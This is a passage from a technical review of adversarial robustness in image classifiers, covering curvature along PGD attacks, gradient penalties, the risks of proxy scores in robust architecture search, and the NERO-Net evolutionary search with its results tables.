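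In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) trained four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tracked curvature, measured as relative sharpness, at every step of a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose for about three steps and then fell, while the loss kept rising before it levelled off. The images had passed through a sharp region into a flat one, the "uncanny valley" of the title, where the network still misclassified them. On CIFAR-100, the clean images already lay in a fairly sharp region, but the attack again ended in a flat one.

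Adversarial training moved the flat region further from the original input. Networks trained with a larger perturbation limit reached peak sharpness later in the attack, and for the most strongly trained networks, sharpness stayed high throughout a 20-step attack at 12/255. Stronger attacks could still find flat regions around adversarially trained networks. In three language models the effect was weaker, and adversarial prompts rarely reached a truly flat region. Walter and colleagues suggest that text is harder to attack because it can't change by arbitrarily small amounts.

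Relative sharpness concerns the last layer's weights, and neither of the two papers by Walter and colleagues tracks the input Hessian along the attack. But in a ReLU network, relative sharpness and the input Hessian contain the same probability term, so input curvature probably follows a similar path. It does in the linear classifier with its score multiplied by 10, where the curvature is 0.0045 at the image, 25 at the decision boundary, and 0.0045 again at a distance of 1 on the wrong side. We therefore can't tell from low curvature whether the network is right.

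A region can be flat in this sense and still have a steep slope. Walter and colleagues describe the gradients in the valley as nearly vanishing, but on the wrong side of the linear classifier's boundary the loss is a steep straight line, with a gradient norm of 10 compared with 0.0005 at the original image.

There is also evidence that local measurements reach further than these examples suggest. The gradient-penalised Swin Transformer of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues nearly matched adversarial training under AutoAttack at small limits:

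| Perturbation limit | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 72.0% | 72.5% | 0.4 points |
| 2/255 | 66.2% | 67.4% | 1.2 points |
| 4/255 | 51.6% | 56.1% | 4.5 points |

Under 100-step PGD, the gap stayed below ten points at every limit up to 32/255. The adversarial training used a limit of 4/255, so training for a smaller limit might have widened the gap in the first two rows. Still, for this network, controlling the slope at the image gave most of the available robustness at 4/255. Architecture search is harder because it involves telling apart designs that nobody has trained to be smooth.

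### Picking the highest score

A proxy can be right on average and still choose badly. The five designs below have proxy errors that average to zero.

| Design | True robust accuracy | Proxy's error | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | +5 | 53% |
| B | 49% | −2 | 47% |
| C | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| D | 51% | +1 | 52% |
| E | 52% | −4 | 48% |

The search picks A, the least robust design, because A's score overestimates its robustness the most. With more candidates, the top score can be further from the design's true robustness.

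Errors with a systematic cause, such as vanishing gradients, are worse. Suppose 2% of the designs in a search space have a fault that always gives them a top score. A search that scores 10 random designs has an 18% chance of picking a faulty one. The chance rises to 87% with 100 designs and nearly 100% with 1,000, so extra searching makes the result worse.

### Shortlist, then attack

A workable safeguard is to use the proxy to pick several finalists, then adversarially train and attack all of them. In the five-design example, testing the two highest scorers would show that D is better than A. The next table extends the earlier calculation for 1,000 designs and a proxy with a tau of 0.33. The last column gives roughly how many random designs someone would have to train and attack to do equally well without a proxy.

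| Finalists | Average robustness of the best, in standard deviations above the mean | Gradients for adversarial training | Equivalent random designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 80 million | 11 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 400 million | 80 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 800 million | 150 |

Adversarially training ten finalists takes 1% of the compute needed to do the same for all 1,000 designs, and it recovers most of the average difference of 3.2 between the proxy's first choice and the best design available.

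These figures assume normally distributed errors. If 2% of the 1,000 designs had the fault above, those 20 designs could fill every place on the shortlist. A few epochs of normal training would remove designs that can't learn at all. Five epochs for each of the top 50 would take about 12.5 million gradients, less than a sixth of one adversarial training run. It also makes sense to pick some finalists by an unrelated signal, such as parameter count, so that one fault can't affect them all.

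Choosing among finalists also means selecting by noisy scores. On 5,000 images, a robust accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, before counting differences between training runs. The choice should therefore use held-out training images, with the test set kept for a single AutoAttack run on the winner.

AutoAttack is an imperfect final test of robustness. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that it doesn't show how close it came to the worst case, and that rankings at one perturbation limit may not hold at another. When they varied the limit for attacks on individual pixel values, all ten ImageNet defences they ranked moved by at least two places. They recommend measuring accuracy across the whole range of limits, which would be practical for a handful of finalists.

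### A search that attacks every candidate

The alternative to a proxy is to attack each candidate during the search. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) does this with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a design, tests the variants and builds on the best. Each of five runs evaluated 400 candidates over 100 generations. The search trained each candidate normally on CIFAR-10 for 10 to 30 minutes, then attacked it with FGSM at 8/255. Training alone therefore took 67 to 200 hours per run, compared with 25 minutes for Feng and colleagues' whole search.

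Valentim and colleagues chose FGSM because a stronger attack would have pushed every normally trained candidate close to zero, leaving nothing to select on. The score to maximise was

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C A}{C+\beta^2 A}, \qquad \beta = 4$$

where C is clean accuracy and A is the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack. The best candidate had C = 87.5% and A = 33.3%, which gives a score of 0.798. At that point, ten more points of clean accuracy would add 0.077 to the score, and ten more points of accuracy under attack only 0.027. Early in each run the score was clean accuracy alone, until the population's average reached 80%.

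Measuring robustness directly can also mislead. In preliminary runs, evolution sometimes produced networks that gave nearly every image the same label. An attacker can hardly change such a network's predictions, so A is very high on the few images it classifies correctly. Valentim and colleagues therefore penalised any network that assigned more than 90% of images to one class, along with any whose training loss became infinite or undefined.

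They started the search from NSGA-Net, an earlier design found by an evolutionary search for accuracy, and later trained both NSGA-Net and the new design ten times under each regime. They report accuracy under attack as a share of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack. The table converts this to a share of all test images.

| Training and test | NSGA-Net (starting point) | NERO-Net (result) |
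|---|---|---|
| Normal, clean | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| Normal, FGSM | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Normal, 20-step PGD | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial, clean | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial, AutoAttack at 8/255 | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| Adversarial, reduced AutoAttack, Euclidean limit 0.5 | 51.6% | 59.7% |

The search improved the quantity it measured, and the new design gained almost seven points under FGSM after normal training. After adversarial training, however, it was six points worse than the design the search started from, at the perturbation limit used in the search. Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the adversarially trained network's results, because the last two attacks in AutoAttack, including the gradient-free one, lowered its accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

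Valentim and colleagues suggest that the new design needs more training, or different settings, because it has 26.7 million parameters compared with NSGA-Net's 3.4 million. They did not test this suggestion for adversarial training. They also point to the eight-point advantage under the Euclidean limit, which was not a goal of the search.

Across NAS-Bench-201, accuracy under FGSM after normal training closely tracked robust accuracy after adversarial training. But a correlation over thousands of mostly mediocre designs is evidently a poor guide when a search maximizes one measurement. Valentim and colleagues took only the fittest candidate forward. If they had also shortlisted the starting design, they would have chosen NSGA-Net at the 8/255 limit, with an eighth of the parameters.
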